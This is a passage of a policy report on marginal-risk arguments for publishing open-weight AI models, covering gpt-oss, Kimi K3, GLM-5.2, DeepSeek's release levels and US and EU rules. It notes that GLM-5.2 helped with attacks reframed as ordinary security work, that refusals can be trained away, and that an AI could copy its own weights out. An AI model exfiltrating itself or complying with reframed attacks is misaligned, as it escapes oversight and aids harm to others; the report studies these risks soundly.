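Retraining only gpt-oss was cautious, since it tended to make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But it also leaves the most relevant number unknown, because an attacker choosing between two downloadable models cares about how capable each would be after retraining, and OpenAI measured that only for gpt-oss.

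Wallace and colleagues also made a comparison that was fairer to gpt-oss, testing the original model and its rivals without browsing. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. But this comparison is weak evidence about worst-case misuse, because it would miss the danger if gpt-oss responded better to malicious training than the others do.

The choice of rival has the opposite effect. OpenAI claims that on most tests some existing open model comes close to gpt-oss, but which one varies by test. In the table, Kimi K2 is the strongest rival on tacit knowledge, Qwen 3 Thinking on the Gryphon questions, and DeepSeek R1 on the other two. No single downloadable model has all of those scores.

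The fine-tuned gpt-oss averages 50.3 across the four tests. It leads DeepSeek R1, the best single rival, by 4 points, since R1 averages 46.3. Using the best rival score on each test instead raises the rivals' average to 48.4 and cuts the lead to less than 2 points. These averages are a crude measure because the tests are so different.

An attacker could download all three rivals and use each for what it does best, so the combined score has some meaning. But a novice may not know which model is best at each step, and would have to run several very large models to find out. One model that is good at every step would help a novice more than the three rivals would.

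Saying "most" also obscures that gpt-oss had its clearest lead on TroubleshootingBench, which may be the most informative of the four tests because its procedures were not online for any model to memorise. Even as released, without further fine-tuning, gpt-oss was more than 4 points ahead of every rival open model on that test.

Scores also leave out how easy a model is to use. Gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* compares its size with 235 billion parameters for the Qwen model, 671 billion for DeepSeek R1 and about a trillion for Kimi K2. Mowshowitz isn't sure the difference matters for misuse. But it could matter for an attacker with little money.

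On the other hand, gpt-oss-120b often makes things up. OpenAI found that, without web access, it gave wrong answers to 78% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. Such errors would seriously handicap a novice who can't recognise them, although browsing should make them less common. Wallace and colleagues list both the ease of running a model and its rate of invented answers among the factors they did not count.

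### METR's review and why ProtocolQA mattered

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. According to METR, OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine. METR itself counted eight, perhaps because it considered one urgent item only partly addressed.

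Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. In OpenAI's tests, o3 beat the expert scores on three of the four biology tests then in use, all but ProtocolQA. METR inferred that this one test could decide whether OpenAI classified a model as High, so errors in it mattered. METR reports that an earlier version had overestimated how well models did, and that OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on more material resembling ProtocolQA, so that a low score would be less likely to reflect too little training on similar material.

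Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed. The effect of keeping it depends on how OpenAI combines its results. If a model must beat the experts on every test to count as High, each extra test that models fail makes the label less likely, whereas an extra test only adds information if OpenAI weighs the results together.

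Among METR's urgent items, OpenAI only partly addressed the request for clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it judges the evidence as a whole. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or explain how it had set them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below experts on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, but without those thresholds they can't check how far below High that puts it.

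METR reviewed the method, and its involvement is not an endorsement of the release. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not consider whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account. METR writes that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference, in the passage about thresholds, to differences between the draft and published versions of the paper, but that its conclusions did not change.

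The assessment is also limited by the attacker it assumed. METR was not asked to consider actors with more resources, such as a biology start-up that might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result. An attacker could then download a more capable model without paying for the training.

### How much did the comparison matter?

OpenAI had two reasons to release gpt-oss, and either might have been enough. The table shows what two possible rules would have required for each pair of answers.

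| Could an attacker reach High? | Would the release advance open models? | Rule 1: publish only if both answers are no | Rule 2: publish if either answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Publish | Publish |
| No | Yes | Hold back | Publish |
| Yes | No | Hold back | Publish |
| Yes | Yes | Hold back | Hold back |

OpenAI placed gpt-oss in the first row, where both rules allow publication, so the release doesn't show which rule the company was following. Under the first rule, the comparison with rivals is an additional requirement that could only have prevented the release. Under the second, the comparison can justify releasing a model that exceeds the capability threshold.

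OpenAI's wording suggests the first rule, because the company asked whether gpt-oss would advance open models "even without reaching High capability". Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's two tests amount to the right rule for a company that publishes weights, as long as different answers would have stopped the release. OpenAI doesn't say what it would have done if the second answer had been yes.

Wallace and colleagues write that they gave "differential harm" more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because OpenAI can't usefully intervene after publishing weights. They define differential harm as the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies, which is close to marginal risk.

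That is a good reason to make the comparison, but it doesn't show that a small difference should excuse a high level of danger. A company that can't correct a mistake also has more reason to be careful about the absolute level. Wallace and colleagues believe the marginal risk of gpt-oss is small, both because of its absolute capability and because of how it compares with other open models. But they caution that their results are noisy and that developers should consider absolute risk too, since a series of releases could push the open frontier to High or Critical without any single large jump.

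The comparison matters most if OpenAI was wrong about the first question. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a 35% chance for o3. These are one informed person's guesses, but the evidence gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's answer. OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT agent model as High in biology only weeks earlier, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed close to o3 on several tests.

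If the possibility that Greenblatt put at 25% turned out to be true, gpt-oss would belong in the third row of the table. OpenAI's only remaining justification for the release would be that other open models were nearly as good. Those models would probably be at or near the High threshold too. The best open models would then have reached a level of capability that OpenAI considers dangerous, while each developer could still say that its own release had added little risk.

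The tests can't settle whether that happened, because most are harmless stand-ins for the skills an attacker would need. A commenter on Greenblatt's post who has worked in a laboratory points out that much of the necessary skill is physical, such as holding a pipette without contaminating the sample, and is hard to write down or measure. The scores could therefore overstate the danger, since a model can't pass on these skills in text. With this much uncertainty, a comparison between models may be easier to trust than a verdict on any one of them, which helps explain why OpenAI found the comparison useful.

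OpenAI also tried to reduce the absolute danger by filtering its training data, cutting several biology-related datasets roughly in half. But when Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model trained without those cuts, it did about as well in biology as gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering was not an easy way to reduce the danger, though they add that an attacker who restored the missing data might not gain much quickly either. Halving the data is mild filtering, so this result is weak evidence about what stricter removal could achieve.

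### The case for release and the objections

In the launch announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that releasing gpt-oss would do far more good than harm. He wrote that people should be able to control and modify their own AI, that running a model privately has obvious benefits, and that the world should be able to build on open technology made in the United States. He also expected the models to speed up research. OpenAI gives health care as an example, since privacy and cost can matter greatly in poorer countries. On HealthBench, a test of realistic medical conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6%, against 59.8% for o3.

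Some of these benefits, such as running the model privately, are as useful to attackers as to clinics. The model's American origin may matter to hospitals and governments but is probably of little use to someone planning an attack.

Greenblatt narrowly favoured the release. He expected it to reduce deaths in the longer term, partly by helping safety researchers, including those at Redwood. But his rough guess was that it would also cause perhaps 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism, averaged over possible futures. He said this estimate would be higher if OpenAI were the only company releasing such models, or if the other companies releasing them were always at least as careful.

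His estimate is therefore of marginal risk, since it already accounts for the models that other companies have published, and it is still far from zero. Greenblatt accepted that gpt-oss wasn't much better than other open models for biological misuse. But he thought the overall risk from models this capable mattered more for avoiding a race to the bottom, and he didn't think OpenAI's tests ruled out High.

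One commenter on Greenblatt's post was less worried, arguing that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss to do well on standard tests, that it did much worse on unusual ones, and that it wasn't capable enough to pose much risk. Greenblatt found this plausible but suspected that many competing open models had the same flaw. If so, accounting for it would lower estimates of gpt-oss's absolute capability more than its standing relative to those models.

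David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar". He reasoned that gpt-oss was unlikely to be more useful than models already available without monitoring, and that those models could already enable bioterrorism. Even if this marginal-risk argument is correct about gpt-oss, the situation it describes would still be alarming.

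Mowshowitz accepts much of the same logic. He writes that once someone else has made the situation dangerous, matching them doesn't make it much worse, and that a rule of "no better at all" would have to be a norm that everyone followed. But he doubts that OpenAI's improvement was as small as the company claimed, and thinks one of its charts shows a potentially substantial jump. In his summary, OpenAI made a smaller, cheaper and more effective model and published it because it was better than what was already out, but not too much better, and the next company can then do the same.

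Mowshowitz's main complaint is that the release helps OpenAI's competitors, not that it raises the risk of bioweapons. Gpt-oss shows its reasoning unfiltered, and other developers can train their own models on its answers (distillation). He predicted that Chinese companies would use it to work out OpenAI's methods and catch up faster, so he called the release a huge mistake. OpenAI's second question did not cover this effect, because it concerned only what gpt-oss could do on the day of release. If he is right, part of the marginal risk comes from stronger models that others build using gpt-oss, and comparing test scores cannot measure that part.

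### Gpt-oss as the next baseline

After OpenAI released the weights, later developers could compare their own models with gpt-oss as well as with earlier open models. Microsoft's February 2025 framework, for example, refers to "currently available" open-weight models, which have included gpt-oss since August 2025. The released version of gpt-oss scored 23.0% on TroubleshootingBench, raising the best score among the open models in OpenAI's comparison from 18.4%.

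A later developer would also have to decide which version of gpt-oss to compare its model against. The fine-tuned version scored 25.7% on that test, but OpenAI kept it private. A developer who treated 25.7% as the existing standard would be assuming that attackers had already matched OpenAI's retraining, and its model would seem to add less risk. The careful approach would be to retrain both models in the same way and compare the results, but this is expensive, and Wallace and colleagues could not do it for the rival models.

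None of this shows that a later developer cited gpt-oss to justify a release. When developers don't publish a comparison, outsiders can't tell which models they compared theirs with. In August 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that Meta and DeepSeek released open-weight models without visibly asking what an attacker could turn them into. Wallace and colleagues hoped that their method would guide other companies' open-weight releases. A company that adopted it would have to publish the scores of the models it compared its own with, so outsiders could see whether gpt-oss was among them.

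## Do the developers who lead in open weights justify their releases this way?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, on 6 November 2025, about three months after OpenAI released gpt-oss. It beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight tests run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. CAISI judged that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better a month later. If the most permissive developer sets the standard for everyone, these companies' reasons for publishing their models matter more than OpenAI's.

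Kimi K2 Thinking also shows how hard it can be to identify the best existing open model. It led gpt-oss by 50.5% to 42.2% on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on real software flaws, but trailed by 40.0% to 49.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. In its first month, it had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had in its first month. A later developer could truthfully have cited Kimi K2 Thinking as a model already available to attackers, although few people had tried it.

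### GLM-5.2 and the missing safety results

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed on 8 July. GLM-5.2 solved about 39% of CAISI's difficult hacking challenges, compared with 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. If CAISI is right that GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking at the time, Z.ai could not have defended the release by saying that the model only matched what was already public.

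Z.ai did compare GLM-5.2 with other models, but in order to advertise it. The company called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests and placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, which models could not have seen in training.

According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results for hacking, safeguards or how easily outsiders could hijack the model, though it may have run such tests privately. But Z.ai is one of the two organisations behind the framework by Tse and colleagues, which advises developers to find out how much harmful ability an attacker could get from the weights.

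CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards after the weights were released. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software flaws, without the malicious framing and with up to 300 turns for each, and it never refused. Anyone who presents an attack as ordinary security work can therefore expect the model to help.

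GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. CAISI scored how fully the model answered, not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded. This resistance protects the model's user, but it doesn't stop the user from using the model to harm others.

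CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested only prompting and did not try to remove the model's refusals. The model's capabilities are therefore a better guide than those results to what the release added.

### Testing Kimi K3 before the weights came out

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. For a few days, outsiders could see what the model could do while Moonshot could still decide not to release the weights.

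The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each of 16 milestones, from reaching the flawed code to running any program it chooses on the target. The second test was the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had already used to test GLM-5.2. The Decoder gives the exact ExploitBench percentages.

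| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws (of 41) that gave full control of the target | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes list four earlier models that had done so, all closed, and the best of those succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

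K3's results look reassuring next to those of the leading American models, which were far ahead, but worrying next to GLM-5.2's. K3 scored about a third higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and got six steps further into the network. The size of the improvement also varied by test. K3 closed about 15% of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models on ExploitBench, and about 34% on the network attack.

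Only the comparison with GLM-5.2 shows what publishing K3's weights would add to the tools people can download. The comparison with American models also makes K3 look safer than it was, because the institutes switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, while the public gets versions with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. A weaker model that always attempts the attack may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that blocks the request.

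The institutes concluded that K3 was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it a way into the network. The simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate route to the end. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They published no results on biology and described no attempt to retrain K3 as an attacker might.

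Moonshot later published the weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed. The licence requires some companies that sell access to K3 to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and larger products to display its branding. These terms would not deter a hacker. The institutes did not recommend for or against publication. Moonshot had announced the release date before they reported, so their assessment gave defenders a few days' notice, but there is no sign that the result could have changed the plan.

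Moonshot's comparisons at launch resembled Z.ai's. According to CBS News, Moonshot said K3 trailed the top Anthropic and OpenAI models overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests that, if he is right, K3's weakness at hacking may come from Anthropic's filters, which block advanced hacking requests and so would have left K3 little to learn from. In that case, a closed developer that dropped its filters because a capable open model existed would also give the next open model better training material. The accusation is unproven, though, and K3 could be weak at hacking for many other reasons.

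### Moonshot's "absolute frontier"

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping the model's general coding skills. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

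This is marginal-risk reasoning with a moving baseline, and "absolute" most naturally means that the baseline includes closed models. If so, the limit is very loose. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. If a future Moonshot model scored 70%, attackers would have a model with more than twice K3's score, and the warning window for those skills would be almost closed. Moonshot would still have kept its word, because the model would not extend the frontier.

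Moonshot may be stricter in practice, since it accepted a weaker model when its stated aim probably didn't require one. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the precautions. Nobody outside the company has verified those scores. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, so the precautions slowed the rise in the capabilities of models people can download but didn't stop it.

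Moonshot also said that open-weight models let more organisations check and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But filtering out hacking skill presumably also makes the model worse at finding and fixing security flaws.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek, whose models had done the most to draw attention to Chinese open weights, published a much more detailed rule on 3 December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

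- **L1:** The model is weaker in that area than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish it after the usual safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but is still below the global frontier. DeepSeek must first analyse the model against the company's red lines, reduce the risks and obtain approval.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the global frontier. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if it has documented a sufficient safety margin below the red lines.

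DeepSeek tests, without the filters it runs on its own service, every model it might publish. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports that at L2 the company should consider releasing a model in stages, which could give outsiders an interval like the one they had with Kimi K3.

The boundary between L1 and L2 shifts as rivals release models. Suppose DeepSeek judged hacking ability by ExploitBench alone and took the American average of 76.2% as the frontier. The table shows how it would have classified four hypothetical models before and after Moonshot published Kimi K3.

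| Score of DeepSeek's model | Level before K3's weights | Level after K3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | L1 | L1 |
| 30% | L2 | L1 |
| 50% | L2 | L2 |
| 80% | L3 | L3 |

The model at 30% no longer gets the extra analysis because of Moonshot's decision. This is defensible if attackers can use K3 as easily as DeepSeek's model. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs expensive hardware. A small DeepSeek model that scored slightly lower would count as L1 even though far more people could run it.

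In other respects the rule is stricter than the usual argument. A model that matches the best open one falls under L2, so DeepSeek doesn't assume that matching adds no risk. The red lines also work more like a fixed baseline. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 观察者网, says DeepSeek took them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines red lines by where people use a model, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do.

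This combination would catch many of the small steps in the earlier illustration, where each of twelve releases went 3 points beyond the last. If DeepSeek had made all twelve, every one would have been at least L2, and a red line at 120 would have stopped the seventh, at 121. But if a rival had published the model at 136, DeepSeek could have released one at 130 under L1, with only the usual assessment. The red line therefore restricts DeepSeek much more when it leads than when it follows a rival.

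DeepSeek's own staff decide whether a model clears the red lines. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that a new ethics committee must approve L2 and L3 releases. The committee has at least seven members from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek records the safety margin for an L3 model internally, where outsiders can't check it.

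It is also unclear whether the policy still stands. 观察者网 noticed on 4 December, a day after publication, that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website. Its contents are known because users had saved copies, but DeepSeek can more easily depart from a policy it no longer displays.

In its September 2026 report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek claimed a new state of the art among open-source models on cybersecurity tasks. The company made the claim to promote the model, but under the policy that followed in December, the same result would have put the model at L2 or above and triggered the analysis.

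DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 independently, and Concordia published the result on 25 November, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). If "0813" is a date, as in the names of earlier DeepSeek versions, the assessment appeared more than three months after the model was finished. CAISI had been able to download an earlier version of V4 Pro by July. An assessment that late can't inform the decision to publish the model, though it can warn defenders and help improve the next one.

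### The case Google and NVIDIA make

Some Western companies that publish weights have defended open models by pointing to their benefits. In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The signatories included Microsoft, Google, which publishes the Gemma models, and NVIDIA, which publishes the Nemotron models. According to CBS News, they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models strengthen defence and help people find and fix flaws.

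Part of the letter comes close to marginal-risk reasoning. The companies wrote that because attackers already use advanced AI, defenders need models with comparable abilities. Like a developer that cites an existing open model, they treat the danger as already present. But they conclude that a release does a lot of good, not that it adds little harm.

The two arguments are hard to use together, because a model that only matches what people can already download does little for defenders either. Defenders may still gain more than attackers from a better model, but the companies would have to show that for the specific model. A letter about legislation isn't evidence of how Google decides whether to publish a version of Gemma, or how NVIDIA decides whether to publish a version of Nemotron.

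### Leading without giving reasons

Most Chinese releases have come with no published safety results. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. The count probably includes many small models and minor variants that nobody would expect to be dangerous, so it is weaker evidence about the strongest ones. Developers may also have run tests without publishing the results.

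We can't tell from a company's silence why it published a model. Someone at Z.ai may have reasoned privately that GLM-5.2 added little to what closed models could already do. But commercial and political motives are a simpler explanation. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot compete with American companies on price and on letting customers run and adapt the models themselves, and that China's leader has encouraged openness alongside security. A company with those motives doesn't need marginal-risk reasoning to decide to release a model.

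This weakens one version of the claim that marginal-risk reasoning drives risk upward. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were each better at hacking than the best open model available when they were released, so neither developer could have argued that its model only matched what was already available. There is no reason to think Z.ai or Moonshot would have held back if OpenAI had renounced comparisons with open models in 2025. Marginal-risk reasoning can explain why other companies follow such releases, but the leaders' public statements do not show that it caused them to publish.

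The leaders' models still serve as the baseline for companies that do use marginal-risk reasoning. Whatever Moonshot's motives were, a developer with a clause like OpenAI's can download K3, confirm that its safeguards don't stop attacks, and cite the result. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* describes commentators who use releases like this to urge American companies to stop taking precautions and switch off their filters, on the grounds that the capabilities are already out. The passage doesn't describe a company that gave in to that pressure.

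By the end of 2026, some leading developers were also becoming more careful. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent had released advanced models with reduced hacking ability, as Moonshot had done. A developer looking for a permissive example therefore has to rely on older models, whose weights are still in circulation.

Moonshot's and DeepSeek's written rules also tie the open frontier to the closed one. Moonshot's stated limit rises when the best models in the world improve, and each stronger open model from Moonshot raises the level at which DeepSeek has to examine its own models more closely. 程 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced slowdowns in the first week of December to work on security and alignment. If they do slow down, Moonshot's limit will rise more slowly, though K3 is still far below it.

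## Do laws and regulators measure risk against existing open models?

A baseline set in law binds more developers than one set in a company's policy. It also lasts longer, because a company can't withdraw a law the way DeepSeek could take its release policy off its website a day after publishing it.

Governments have used existing open models as a baseline mainly in rules about securing closed weights or exporting them. Those rules stop applying to a closed model once anyone can download a better one. Rules about how dangerous a model may be give developers less room to make that comparison, and California's law excludes other AI models from it.

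### What the US government advised in 2024

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a government study of open-weight models, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried out. Its July 2024 recommendations embraced openness while calling for active monitoring of the risks (NTIA, 2024).

The agency built its analysis on marginal risk. A risk of open weights counted as marginal only if it met three conditions:

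1. It is greater for capable open-weight models than for equally capable closed ones.
2. It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, or from other technologies, such as search engines.
3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above the risk from those already published.

The baseline for the last condition changes as better open-weight models are released. A risk has to meet all three conditions, so the most demanding comparison decides the result. In the earlier example of novices attempting a dangerous laboratory task, 30 more in 100 succeeded with the new model than with the tools of 2021, but only 2 more than with the best existing open-weight model, so only those 2 count under NTIA's definition.

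NTIA had a practical reason for measuring risk against existing open models. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a restriction works best before the weights are published, and officials considering one need to know what it would prevent. The agency added that the comparison matters most for policies that restrict access to weights, and that many policies don't restrict it.

The comparison with existing open models seems to have been mostly NTIA's own addition. NTIA quoted more than a dozen comments supporting marginal-risk analysis, from organisations as different as Meta and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The comments that named a baseline usually named closed models or older technology. Meta named both and no others.

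NTIA also warned that publishing a dangerous open model doesn't become sensible just because equally dangerous systems are already available. But under its definition, such a model has almost no marginal risk. An official who wanted to act on the warning would need another standard, such as a limit on absolute risk, and the definition doesn't include one.

NTIA saw another problem with its method, which is that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that could justify holding back a model might arrive only after its release. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA recommended that the government assess the lag between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and in open ones. That lag is the warning window. Officials could then restrict access to models or take other measures if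 the evidence called for it.

### How the EU treats a model that matches others

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it ties to high-impact capabilities. It defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This baseline rises as the best models improve, but a model that matches it gets extra duties, whereas developers argue that matching existing models adds little risk.

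On its own, the definition could miss an open-weight model that trails the best closed models by several months, even if it were the most dangerous model anyone could download. The Act partly addresses this problem with a fixed threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication).

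Companies can use a voluntary code to show that they meet these duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its safety and security commitments. The European Commission describes the safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

A company that signs must divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain which risks it considers acceptable, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. The commitments make no exception for a danger that a rival's model already poses, but the company has some discretion because it writes its own tiers and may study other models' capabilities when it estimates risk.

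The commitments are harder to meet for open-weight models. If a risk becomes unacceptable, a signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The safety margin it sets before release must therefore allow for later improvements in capability and for people disabling the safeguards. One measure Samwald and colleagues suggest is withholding the weights at first and giving access in stages.

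### When the EU lifts the duty to guard weights

Signatories must also protect their weights from theft. The protections must withstand at least a team of about ten experienced hackers spending several months and up to €1 million on the attack, as well as threats from inside the company. But a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights people can download.

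This resembles Google DeepMind's exception for security and is reasonable for the same reason, but the EU's wording is stricter in two ways. The protected model has to be worse than an open model, so matching one isn't enough. The better model also has to be available for download, so a closed model that people use through an app doesn't count.

Samwald and colleagues specify that such comparisons use a single version of a model. A company therefore can't combine the best scores of several open models, which OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss in effect allowed. It remains unclear how to compare two models with different strengths. Kimi K2 Thinking did better than gpt-oss at attacking real software flaws but worse on hacking challenges, so neither was plainly inferior. The safest reading is that the open model must be better at every dangerous skill.

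Once someone publishes a strong open-weight model, the exemption permanently covers every weaker closed model, because the open model will stay available. This does little harm where theft is concerned, because the duty to protect a model ends only when that protection has lost most of its value.

The argument is weaker for another danger that the same duty covers. The code's definition of insider threats includes an AI model that copies its own weights out of the company, and a downloadable rival doesn't make that less likely. This gap in the security duty probably matters little at first, because a weaker model may be unable to copy itself out. It would matter more once the best open-weight models could copy themselves out of a secure system, because a slightly weaker closed model might then have the same ability and no security duty.

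The exemption covers only security, so the company must still assess the model's risks, limit them and report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

### A baseline made from a safe model

The code allows one other comparison, with a "safe reference model." If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" with respect to a given risk, the company need not give outside evaluators free access to the model after launch to study that risk. If the model qualifies, the company also need not publish a summary of its safety report.

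The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two of the conditions. The reference model must already have been shown to comply with the code, and the new model must perform comparably on benchmarks. This paraphrase is weaker evidence than the legal wording, but the code itself requires the company to justify, in its report to the AI Office, how both models meet the criteria.

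On that description, a developer could not use an unassessed model as its reference just because people can download it. Kimi K3 will attempt attacks, so it would not qualify unless someone had shown that its risks were acceptable. The comparison is closer to the European transport rule that a new system must be at least as good as the existing state of the art.

Comparisons could still form a chain. Suppose model B qualifies because it resembles model A, and the developer of model C then cites B. If a "comparable" model can score slightly higher each time, C could be noticeably more capable than A without getting the full outside tests. Regulators could prevent this by requiring every company to compare its model with one that has been through those tests itself, much as drug researchers can set their margins from the original drug's results.

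For safeguards, the code uses the best current practice as its baseline. Samwald and colleagues write that signatories will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, and companies must update their frameworks to keep up with it. A careful developer who invents a better defence can therefore raise what regulators expect of other developers.

### An export limit that rose with open models

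The clearest legal example of a moving baseline was the AI Diffusion Rule, an American export rule announced in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) summarises the rule, which required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. It initially covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

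The bureau did not control open weights. It also exempted closed models "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models", even if their training exceeded the 10^26 limit.

*The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that a closed model was exempt if its training had used fewer operations than that of the most advanced published model. The limit could therefore "float upwards" as developers published larger models.

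The rule treated modified open models similarly. A company could take an open-weight model, train it further in private and export the result without a licence if the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The table shows how both limits would have changed, in units of 10^26 operations.

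| Training of the most advanced open model | A closed model needs a licence from | Extra private training allowed on an open model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

Both limits stay fixed until an open model is trained with more than 10^26 operations, then rise in proportion to that model's training compute. If a developer published an open model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the licence limit would quadruple without any official deciding to raise it.

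Much of this makes sense for an export rule. If a foreign intelligence service can download a better model for free, blocking the sale of a worse one only hurts the seller. The rule never restricted publishing, so it did not let anyone publish a dangerous model on the ground that others had done so. American export law doesn't cover published technology, so a company that would have needed a licence to sell its weights to a firm in India could have posted them online for anyone to download.

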